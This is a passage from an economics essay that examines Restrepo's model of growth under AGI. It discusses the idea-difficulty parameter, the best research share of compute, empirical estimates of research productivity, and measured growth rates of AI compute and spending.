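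Relaxing this premise changes the path equation. Suppose that each 1% rise in the technology level makes AI k% more efficient in its use of compute. The research input then grows at g_Q + k × g_Z, and the equation becomes

growth rate of g_Z = g_Q − (β − k) × g_Z

If k is less than β, technology still approaches a constant growth rate, now g_Q/(β − k). With k = 1 in the running example, technology grows at 15%. Output grows at 60%, because AI also becomes 15% more efficient at production each year. If k equals β, growth accelerates for as long as compute grows. If k is greater than β, growth accelerates even with constant compute, and output becomes infinite at a finite date.

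*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses whether this kind of feedback within AI research could keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour, which corresponds to k > β. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. The paper shows that automating all AI research is not enough to guarantee one, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

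Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI performance. An acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, about 60% of the required gain. They also find that the gain per point has been increasing.

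If k were 60% of β in Restrepo's model, long-run technology growth would be 2.5 times what his formula gives. But the estimate applies only to AI software, while Z covers technology throughout the economy. Better algorithms could also help AI with research on algorithms without making it much better at other work, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow acceleration.

Restrepo's premise may also hold in the long run, because algorithms eventually hit theoretical limits, as Thompson and colleagues point out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency and so can improve only by a factor of two. If every kind of AI efficiency has such a limit, the feedback produces a temporary but possibly very large spurt, after which growth returns to g_Q(1 + 1/β). Restrepo's conclusion that AGI need not cause a growth explosion is safest for the period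 after AI software has stopped improving.

### The share of compute used for research

The research share λ does not appear in the growth formula. Technology growth depends on how fast research compute grows, and a fixed share of compute grows as fast as the total, whether the share is 1% or 50%.

The formula does require both production and research to get some compute. Restrepo compares this case with the two extremes. If all compute went to research, a fixed number of people would have to do all the production, so output would grow only through better technology, at g_Q/β. If all compute went to production, a fixed number of human scientists could not sustain technology growth, and output would grow at g_Q. Using compute for both gives the sum of the two rates. In the running example, long-run growth is 10% with all compute in research, 30% with all of it in production and 40% with any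 fixed split. If β were below 1, putting all compute into research would give faster growth than putting it all into production, but a split would still be better than either.

The research share does affect the level of output. In the long run, output is proportional to

(1 − λ) × λ^(1/β)

The first factor is the compute left for production, and the second is the effect of research on technology. Their product is largest when λ = 1/(1 + β), which is 25% if β is 3. The table compares this share with others in the running example. The last column gives the loss of output as a delay, which is the time an economy growing at 40% needs to make it up.

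| Research share | Long-run growth of output | Output relative to a 25% share | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 21% | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 40% | 45% | 2.0 years |
| 10% | 40% | 88% | 0.3 years |
| 25% | 40% | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 84% | 0.4 years |
| 90% | 40% | 20% | 4.0 years |

An economy that put only a thousandth of its compute into research would still be less than four years behind. Output grows so fast that even a large difference in the research share causes only a short delay.

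Increasing the research share lowers output at first. If an economy on its long-run path raises the share from 10% to 25%, output immediately falls by 17% because production has less compute. Technology growth jumps from 10% to 25% a year, then gradually returns to 10%. Output catches up with its old path after 2.2 years and ends up 13% above it. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* finds the same pattern in its model, where moving resources into research speeds up technology growth but temporarily reduces output growth.

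Research compute can grow faster than total compute while its share of the total is rising. In a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Growth of this kind has to end because no share can exceed 100%. Once the research share stops rising, research compute can grow only as fast as total compute.

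### The best research share

Restrepo also calculates the research share that would be best for society in the long run. More research means less output now and more later, so the answer depends on how people value output at different times. Two parameters describe this:

- ρ is the rate at which society discounts future wellbeing merely because it comes later. At ρ = 0.02, wellbeing a year from now counts about 2% less than wellbeing today.
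- γ measures how quickly extra output loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an additional unit of output is worth half as much to people who are twice as rich. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

The best long-run share is

λ* = g_Q / (βρ + (1 + β)γg_Q)

In the running example, with ρ = 0.02 and γ = 1, the economy should use 0.30/(0.06 + 1.20), or about 24%, of its compute for research. Raising ρ to 0.05 lowers the share only to 22%. Raising γ to 2 has a much larger effect, lowering the share to 12%, because research mostly benefits people who will be far richer anyway.

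Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by β makes it easier to interpret:

λ* = g_Z / (ρ + γg_Y)

The numerator is the long-run growth rate of technology. The denominator is the rate of return needed to justify giving up output today for more output later, when people will be richer. In the example, this return is 42% a year, so research must raise output very quickly to be worthwhile.

To see why 24% is the best share, suppose the economy moves an additional 1% of its compute from production to research for one year. Production was using 76% of compute, so output falls by 1.3% that year. At the long-run technology level, devoting all compute to research would raise technology by 42% a year, so the additional 1% raises it by 0.42%. This lead over the original path shrinks by 30% a year, because the economy would have made many of the same discoveries later with its growing compute. Discounting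 reduces the value of the benefit by another 2% a year. The total benefit is 0.42% divided by 0.32, or 1.3% of a year's output, which equals the output lost.

The formula applies only if ρ is greater than g_Y × (1 − γ). Otherwise, the discounted value of all future output is infinite, and the calculation cannot rank plans. When γ is 1 or more, any positive ρ satisfies the condition. With output growing at 40% and ρ at 0.02, γ has to be above 0.95. The condition also implies that λ* is below 1/(1 + β), the share that maximises the long-run level of output.

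Restrepo's July draft had a simpler formula, λ* = 1/(1 + β + ρ), which he has since replaced. It gives 25% for the example, almost the same answer, but leaves out γ and the growth rate of compute. Neither formula predicts what a market economy would do. Because ideas are non-rival, a company that pays for research usually captures only part of its value, so companies may do too little research.

Restrepo adds that research should get priority early on, with a share that starts above λ* and falls towards it. When technology lags far behind the available compute, the economy can make many easy discoveries quickly, and every later unit of compute then benefits from them. In the July draft, Restrepo gave a second reason for this priority, that using AI more for science at first and introducing it gradually into production would disrupt the labour market less.

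The first reason holds only if technology lags behind compute. His Proposition 11 includes this condition, but he does not repeat it when he discusses the result and recommends prioritizing research early. In the running example, the condition is that devoting all compute to research would raise technology by more than 42% a year. The 100-fold jump in research input easily satisfies this, since technology initially grows at 100% a year with only part of the compute in research.

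The path that starts at 1% does not satisfy it. If 24% of compute in research produces technology growth of 1%, putting all compute into research would produce only about 4%. Moving an additional 1% of compute into research for a year would still reduce that year's output by 1.3%, but the benefit would be worth only about 0.3%. A better path would start with a research share below 24% and raise it as compute becomes more abundant.

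## What the idea-difficulty parameter means and how large it is

The idea-difficulty parameter β is the percentage by which research input has to grow each year to keep technology growing at 1% a year. If β is 1, research input has to grow as fast as technology, so technology growth of 2% a year requires research input to double every 35 years. If β is 3, research input has to grow three times as fast as technology and double about every 12 years. After a century of 2% technology growth, the economy would need 7 times its original research input if β is 1, and about 400 times if β is 3.

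If β = 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same absolute amount to the technology level every year. The yearly additions grow if β is below 1, though too slowly to keep the growth rate constant, and shrink if β is above 1. Jones notes that at his figure of about 3 for the US economy, even improvements of a fixed absolute size get harder to achieve.

| β | Research growth needed for 2% technology growth | Output growth divided by compute growth (g_Y/g_Q) | Output growth if compute grows at 30% |
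|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 6 | 180% |
| 1 | 2% | 2 | 60% |
| 3.1 | 6.2% | 1.32 | 40% |
| Infinity | No amount is enough | 1 | 30% |

For any β above 1, output grows between one and two times as fast as compute, so output growth depends more on compute growth than on the exact value of β. Near β = 3.1, a 10% lower β raises the output growth rate by about 3%, while a 10% higher compute growth rate raises it by 10%. Below 1, β matters much more. Halving it from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the ratio of output growth to compute growth from 3.5 to 6.

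### Zero and negative values

The formula divides by β, so it is undefined when β is 0. In that case, the growth rate of technology rises with compute, doubling every 2.3 years if compute grows at 30% a year.

The formula gives the wrong answer when β is negative. At β = −0.5, the multiplier 1 + 1/β is −1, which would mean that output shrinks as fast as compute grows. The formula assumes that technology grows at a constant positive rate, which is impossible if β is negative and compute is growing. Output instead becomes infinite at a finite date. If β is −0.5 and technology initially grows at 2% a year, that date is 100 years away with constant research input and 11 years away if research input grows at 30% a year.

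A small positive β is hard to distinguish from zero for a long time. If compute grows 30% a year and β is 0.05, technology growth eventually levels off at 600% a year, whereas with β at exactly 0 it accelerates forever. But starting from 2%, technology growth would reach 38% after ten years in the first case and 40% in the second, which is too close for anyone to tell the two apart from ten years of data.

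### Duplicated effort

If researchers duplicate one another's work, the parallelisation exponent p in the idea production function is below 1:

growth rate of Z = Z^(−β) × R^p

If p is 0.5, doubling the research input raises technology growth by only 41%, and doubling technology growth takes four times the input. In the long run, technology grows at p × g_Q/β, so output growth is

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + p/β)

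Suppose that p is 0.5, β is 1.5 and compute grows at 30% a year. Then R^p grows at 15%, technology grows at 15% divided by 1.5, or 10%, and output grows at 40%. An economy with p = 1 and β = 3 has the same long-run growth, because only the ratio p/β matters.

This makes it easy to count duplication twice. If research effort grows at 4.5% a year and technology at 1.5%, β/p is 3. A researcher who assumes p = 1 will report a β of 3, and one who assumes p = 0.5 will report 1.5. Someone who combines β = 3 with p = 0.5 will predict half the correct rate of technology growth, such as 5% instead of 10%. Most published values of β assume p = 1, so they are best read as estimates of β/p.

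The true p is probably below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort.

### The whole economy and computer chips

The best-known estimates of β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology, g_Z, divided by the number of researchers. If p is 1, the idea production function implies that research productivity falls at the rate β × g_Z, so dividing its rate of decline by g_Z gives β.

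For the US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Its research input is national spending on "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books, music and films. The paper divides this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of researchers it could have hired.

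According to the 2017 working paper version, this number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or 4.3% a year. TFP growth fell somewhat over the same period, so research productivity dropped by a factor of 41. TFP grew about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell about 5% a year, which puts β above 3. The working paper gives 3.4, and the published version gives 3.1.

For computer chips, the output is the number of transistors on a chip, which grew at 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. The input is R&D spending by semiconductor companies, with conglomerates' spending weighted by the share of their patents that concern semiconductors. Research productivity fell at about 7% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2.

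This value is low because the density of chips has risen about three-million-fold since the early 1970s, while the number of researchers needed to double it has risen more than 18-fold. The US economy, by contrast, needed a 23-fold increase in research for roughly a threefold increase in TFP.

Bloom and colleagues also studied crop yields and individual companies. They estimated β twice for each crop, using different measures of research spending, and got 4.5 and 7.2 for corn, 3.8 and 6.3 for soybeans, and 3.7 and 6.8 for wheat. For cotton they got 2.5 with one measure and −0.9 with the other, so even the sign of β can depend on what counts as research. Across publicly traded companies, the estimates range from 0.9 to 1.8, depending on whether progress is measured by sales, market value, employment or sales per worker.

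The estimate for the whole economy also depends on how researchers' wages are measured. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so pay for a graduate of a given ability may have risen faster than average graduate pay. Research spending would then have paid for fewer good researchers than Bloom and colleagues assume. To allow for this, their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) adds one percentage point a year to wage growth, which lowers β from 3.1 to 2.5. Dividing research spending by GDP per person instead gives 2.6. The chip estimate stays at 0.2 under both adjustments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites another revision, which lowers the 3.1 to 2.4.

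Erdil and colleagues refitted the same US data with a model that allows for random shocks to technology. They estimated β at 5.4 and p at 1.3, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. Research effort and TFP both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974, which makes the two parameters very hard to estimate separately. They calculate that 66 years of data contain about as much information on the separate values as three independent observations would.

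The ratio p/β is easier to estimate. If p is positive, the median estimate is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. Going two standard errors either way puts β/p between 2.8 and 7.2. That range is wide, but the corresponding multiplier is between 1.14 and 1.36, so long-run output growth would vary by only about a fifth.

Erdil and colleagues' more damaging result is that the data do not clearly show any effect of research on productivity. A standard test could not reject p = 0, which would mean that research adds nothing to long-run growth, however much compute it uses. If p were 0, the probability of seeing a relationship this strong by chance would be 0.13. They conclude that anyone who believes research has driven US productivity needs other reasons. One such reason is that people can trace many productive technologies to the research behind them. It is also hard to detect an effect from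 two smooth trends, even where one exists. Still, the evidence for the size of the effect is weaker than the often-quoted 3.1 suggests.

### Software

Erdil and colleagues got a more precise estimate from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its progress by how much less computation it needs to play at a given level, counting every 99 points gained on the Elo scale of chess strength as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers where developers test changes to the program.

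The best fit has β = 0.48 and p = 0.39, so β/p is about 1.2, with a range of roughly 0.9 to 1.9 at two standard errors either way. The statistical test that failed for the US economy succeeds here. If testing had no effect on progress, a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance with probability 0.004. Causation could still run the other way if developers run more tests when they see promising ideas to try.

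Chess also shows that a simple ratio of growth rates can be far off. Stockfish's efficiency grew at 55% a year and testing at 23%, and dividing the second rate by the first would put β/p at 0.42. That calculation is valid only if Stockfish has already reached its long-run path, and the full model gives a value nearly three times as high.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of the researchers publishing in the field. They combined these with broad prior assumptions about the parameters. The table shows the inverse of their estimates of p/β, for comparison with the values of β above.

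| Software | Period | Median β/p | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 0.70 | 0.41–1.22 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 0.63 | 0.27–2.18 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical conditions are compatible) | 1997–2018 | 0.28 | 0.14–0.78 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1998–2018 | 0.93 | 0.32–4.08 |

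All four medians are below 1 and far below the value for the whole economy. However, each rests on a single observation of progress, and the ranges understate the uncertainty. Counting authors also leaves out the computers they use. Erdil and colleagues warn that growth in computing power for experiments may have contributed to software progress. If so, total research input grew faster than the number of authors, and the estimates of β/p are too low.

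### Matching the units

These software and chip estimates cannot go directly into Restrepo's formula. The technology level in that formula raises output one for one, whereas doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the economy's output.

Jones deals with this by raising the stock of ideas to a power, here written s, before multiplying it by labour. If a 1% improvement in some technology raises output by s%, the multiplier becomes 1 + s × p/β. Even if chips had caused all of the 1.5% annual growth in US TFP, s would be only 1.5/35, or 0.043. With β = 0.2, the multiplier would then be 1.21, far below the 6 in the first table.

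TFP is closer to the quantity in the formula, but it also has to be adjusted. Higher TFP lets an economy build more machines, which raise output further. Restrepo's production function has no separate capital, so his Z has to include this effect. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output by 1.5%. With β = 3.1, this raises the multiplier from 1.32 to 1.48.

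TFP is also hard to measure, because economists have to infer it from other data. Erdil and colleagues cite two studies of China after 1978, one that finds TFP growth of 3.6% a year and another that finds roughly none. The studies use different figures for China's output in 1978. US data are less disputed, but the result still depends on which sources of growth economists separate from technology. Jones attributes some past US growth to a better allocation of talent and resources. Removing that part leaves less growth for ideas to explain and implies a higher β.

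Measuring research input raises similar problems. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but could not decide which research to count, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed. For the whole economy, they count only American research, although the United States also uses ideas from abroad. They report in an appendix that measures covering other countries would show a similar or larger fall in research productivity.

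### Harder ideas or other obstacles to growth

Bloom and colleagues' method attributes the whole gap between rising research and flat productivity growth to ideas getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to US firms from 1977 to 2021, then examined separately how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth in sales per worker.

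The link between firms' R&D and their patents did not weaken, and neither did the link between their patents and growth in sales per worker. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose. When a firm increased its R&D by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% near the end. The link between patents and growth in sales per worker was strongest in the later years. The decline was in the growth that firms had in common, regardless of how many patents they had.

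This is good evidence that companies have not become worse at producing patents, but a patent does not represent a fixed amount of technological progress. A rise in patents per dollar is compatible with any β below 1 if each patent adds the same absolute amount to the technology level, but it implies a negative β if each patent adds the same percentage. Fort and colleagues try to account for differences in quality by counting citations and "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. These measures also rose relative to R&D. But many ideas are never patented, and harder discoveries may be concentrated among those.

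Their second step has a more serious limitation. Because ideas are non-rival, much of an idea's value may go to firms other than the one that patented it. Those benefits would show up in the growth that firms share, which is the part that declined. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that weaker spillovers between firms could explain some of the decline. If later ideas are less useful to other firms, ideas have become less valuable in the sense that matters for β.

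Diminishing returns to research at any one time also do not, alone, explain why US productivity growth did not rise. If β were 0 and p were 0.26, the lower of their two estimates for individual firms, the 23-fold increase in research should still have more than doubled growth. Harder ideas or some other obstacle must also have held growth back.

In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, suggests several such obstacles. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to others, slower labour force growth may reduce the number of new firms, and large companies may use political influence to block competitors. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may also now do more research to protect their market position than to make new discoveries.

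The implications for growth under AGI depend on how the obstacle works. Suppose research effort grows at 4.5% a year and measured productivity at 1.5%, so β appears to be 3. If ideas actually add 2.5% a year and an unrelated problem subtracts one percentage point, the true β is 1.8. If compute then grew by 30% a year, output would grow by 46% a year after subtracting that percentage point, compared with 40% if β were 3.

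If the obstacle instead keeps 40% of every idea's gains from reaching the economy, AI's ideas will lose the same share. Output then grows at 40%, as it would if β were 3. The Economic Innovation Group expects such obstacles to remain even if AI supplies many more ideas. In that case, Bloom and colleagues' estimates could be a good guide to future growth even if they are wrong about its cause.

### From human researchers to compute

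Apart from the chess estimate, these values come from the work of human researchers. According to Fort and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) found that research productivity falls temporarily when people who are less suited to research move into it from other work. Copies of an AI system would all be equally capable, so this part of the measured decline may not apply to AI. Bloom and colleagues make a rough correction for falling talent in their appendix, and the resulting β of 2.5 gives a multiplier of 1.4 instead of 1.32.

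The parallelisation exponent, p, could also differ for AI. Many copies of the same system might pursue the same ideas and duplicate more work than people do, or they might coordinate better and duplicate less. Suppose the historical β/p of 3 reflects a β of 1.5 and a human p of 0.5. With compute growing at 30% a year, output would grow at 50% a year if p rose to 1 for AI and at 35% if it fell to 0.25. US data cannot settle this, because they barely distinguish β from p.

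More compute may also expand only part of what research needs. Bloom and colleagues divide all research spending by wages, so their input includes laboratories and equipment as well as people. Their β describes what happens when all of these grow together. Fort and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers and research equipment complement each other, and too little equipment makes ideas harder to find. Restrepo avoids this problem by assuming that compute can do every research task, including physical ones. The chess estimate offers some support for treating compute as research input, since testing on Fishtest is done by computers playing chess, but chess programs are unusually easy to test by computer.

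The largest extrapolation is in the amount of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses β = 3.1 to estimate what would happen if AI research effort first matched human effort and then grew fivefold every year for a decade. Research effort would grow almost ten-million-fold, while the US estimate of β comes from a 23-fold increase. The paper finds that technology would rise about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. With β = 2.4, the same calculation gives a rise of about 175-fold. A modest change in β can therefore greatly change the level of technology after a period of very fast growth, even though it changes the growth rate much less.

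The form of the equation matters even more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers an equation in which ideas do not get harder to find, but technology growth is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Each tenfold increase in researchers then adds the same number of percentage points to growth.

Suppose the United States had 100,000 researchers in the 1930s. Under the logarithmic equation, a 23-fold increase in research input would have raised the technology growth rate by only 27%, which other influences could easily have hidden. If technology growth is now 1.5% a year, a further ten-million-fold increase over a decade would raise it to only about 3%. Under the standard equation with β = 3.1, it would reach about 50% a year by the end of that decade. But if research input kept growing exponentially, technology growth under the logarithmic equation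 would rise by the same number of percentage points each year and eventually exceed any constant rate.

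## How fast compute grows, and what the formula gives for measured rates

Estimates of compute growth range from 26% to 153% a year, depending on which machines and period they cover and how they count computation. These are continuous rates, like g_Q in the formula. With β = 3.1, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, output grows 1.32 times as fast as compute.

### What each estimate counts

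Restrepo's figures for all the world's computers imply growth of 26% a year between 1980 and 2007. He cites a survey by Hilbert and López (2011), but they estimated that the capacity of general-purpose computers rose 58% a year between 1986 and 2007, a continuous rate of 46%, and reached 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. Working backwards at that rate gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ in 1986, so Restrepo's figure of 10¹⁵ for 1980 is probably too high.

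More recent data cover the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the number of chips sold and converts it into "H100-equivalents". Each chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100 chip. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from these chips, and least reliable for Amazon.

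By this measure, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is a continuous rate of 119% a year. That period includes an exceptional surge after ChatGPT's release. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 in the same quarter of 2023.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

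If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth must fall towards the same rate, because recent additions make up most of the stock. This seems to be happening. The stock tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its annual growth at 2.6-fold.

Running AI agents requires fast memory and fast connections between chips as well as a high peak rate of operations. An index that includes memory and connection speed rose 4.6-fold in the same year. These improvements could enter Restrepo's model either as growth in compute or as a fall in α, the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. The choice affects long-run growth because α eventually stops falling in the model.

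Individual AI companies' compute has also grown faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI could grow this fast partly because its share of the world's chips was rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow little faster than the total. The formula describes a whole economy, so the growth rate used in it should be that of total compute.

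### Output growth at the measured rates

| What is growing | Yearly growth factor | Continuous rate | Output growth from the formula | Yearly output factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computers, 1980–2007 (Restrepo's figures) | 1.3 | 26% | 34% | 1.4 |
| General-purpose computers, 1986–2007 | 1.6 | 46% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity since 2024 | 2.5 | 92% | 121% | 3.4 |
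| Total AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6 | 96% | 126% | 3.5 |
| Stock of AI chips since 2022 | 3.3 | 119% | 158% | 4.9 |
| Capacity for running AI agents, latest year | 4.6 | 153% | 202% | 7.5 |

At the average growth rate of the chip stock since 2022, output would grow nearly fivefold a year and double every five months. The choice of compute series matters more than the uncertainty about β. Erdil and colleagues' estimates imply a β between 2.8 and 7.2 for the US economy, and across that range output would grow between 3.9-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

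The formula describes the long run, when AI does all essential work and human labour is a negligible part of the economy's resources, so these numbers are not forecasts. Today, compute is negligible compared with human labour. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the total was about 4 × 10²² operations per second. This is 40 times the figure Restrepo gives for current compute, mostly because his source dates from early 2023.

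Estimates of the brain's computing power cited by Restrepo imply that AI chips would need roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations per second to match the world's population. Even at the lower end, AI chips would supply only 0.04% of the total effective resources in his model. If AI could already do every task, 119% growth in the chips' computing power would add about 0.05 percentage points to output growth, leaving research aside. If that computing power grew 3.3-fold a year from the end of 2025, it would match the population's after 7 to 10 years. At 30% a year, it would take 30 to 47 years.

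The measured rates also leave out the energy that physical work needs. If a machine needs a fixed amount of energy per unit of work, more chips cannot replace that energy, and physical work grows only as fast as the energy supply.

### Growth from spending and growth from better chips

Computing capacity grows when companies spend more on it and when each dollar buys more computation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At these rates, the capacity added each year is 2.2 times the previous year's, and spending accounts for two thirds of the continuous growth rate.

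Nvidia's H100 is more cost-effective than the older A100, providing about 50% more computation per dollar. In Epoch AI's sales data, an A100 costs $12,000 and has 32% of the computing capacity of an H100, which costs $25,000.

The 2.2-fold estimate is lower than the measured growth of 2.5-fold, likely in part because companies are spending a larger share of their budgets on chips. 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News, 2026) reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期* that short-lived equipment, mainly chips, made up about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. Total spending rose about 30%, but spending on short-lived equipment nearly doubled. This shift cannot continue for long, since chips' share of the budget cannot exceed 100%.

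Total spending can't keep outgrowing the economy either. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If that spending kept growing 70% a year while the economy grew 3%, it would reach 10% of world output in less than five years and 100% in about nine.

Spending is still rising. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend over $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion in 2026.

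But companies are increasingly paying for this with savings or outside money. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates that five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

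If spending stopped growing and chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, new capacity would grow at a continuous rate of 26%. If spending stayed at a constant share of an economy growing 3% a year, the rate would be 29%. Both rates are less than a third of the current 92%. At these rates, the formula would give output growth of 35% to 39% a year, ignoring any extra spending that the higher output would fund.

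Growth in the total stock would take a few years to fall that far, so anyone who looked only at the stock would see the slowdown late. Suppose the stock and the yearly additions are both growing 2.5-fold a year when spending stops growing, and no chips wear out. Because each year's purchases are still large compared with the existing stock, the stock's continuous growth rate falls over several years, from 92% to 58% after one year, 39% after three and 32% after five.

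### Slower progress in processors

Chips may not keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year. Thompson and colleagues show that progress in microprocessors, the general-purpose chips in most computers, has slowed. Performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, 29% between 2004 and 2008, and 8% between 2008 and 2013.

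These figures end before the current AI boom and do not cover AI chips. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that graphics processors and other chips that do many calculations at once have kept improving for longer, but argue that these chips face the same physical limits. Components are already approaching the scale of atoms, and shrinking them further will be increasingly difficult and expensive. Adjusting prices for quality is hard, so the slowdown in performance per dollar is less certain than the slowdown in performance.

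The effect on growth could be large. If cost-effectiveness improved by only 8% a year and spending were flat, compute would eventually grow at 7.7% and output at about 10%. Without better chips or algorithms, spending would have to rise in proportion to computing power. Thompson and colleagues warn that if the cost of using AI falls too slowly, investment in compute may stop being worthwhile, and compute could then stay below a ceiling even if AI can technically do all work.

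### Limits on chips and power in 2026

Both supply and money currently limit the growth of computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Its analysis of 2025 production found that the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which connects memory and processors, rather than the processors themselves.

Data centres are another constraint. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. It cut its spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion for the same reason. The company also expects higher memory and storage costs, which raise spending without adding computation. By May 2026, hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

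Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025 while its power capacity tripled, so its computation per watt rose by about a third each year. If the whole industry's computation per watt improved at this pace and its computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, its power use would grow 1.9-fold a year. In five years, AI would need about 23 times as much power as New York State uses now.

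If compute grew only 30% a year, the same improvement in efficiency would be enough to keep power use constant. A power shortage therefore threatens the growth rates of the past few years much more than it threatens slower growth based on better chips.

### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Slower compute growth would also delay the arrival of AI that can do all essential work. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate the delay using the same idea production function as Restrepo. They apply it to AI software, so the technology level is the efficiency of training algorithms and the research input is the compute that companies use for experiments.

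The measure of progress is the "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at a roughly constant rate. In the model, these two trends together imply that a given percentage increase in compute always lengthens the time horizon by about the same percentage.

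To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so differences in their time horizons should mainly reflect compute. A single relationship between compute and time horizon, with a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, explained 91% of the remaining variation. Adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute raised this to 95%. The largest models showed some sign of diminishing returns, and two families are a small sample.

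They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. A model with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued. The delay is longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because AI reaches those milestones later, after more years of slow growth.

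By their estimates, doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37% with the same algorithms, and faster algorithmic progress nearly doubles the long-run effect of compute growth. If companies stopped increasing their spending and compute grew only because chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the time horizon would therefore double about every three years instead of every seven months.

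The model's main weakness is that it assumes compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve algorithms ever faster with the same chips. If that happened, the estimated delays could be far too long. But if the diminishing returns at large sizes are real, the delays are too short, and a time horizon of one week at 50% reliability arrives seven years later than on the past trend, instead of two.

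OpenAI's spending on compute had not yet slowed in 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

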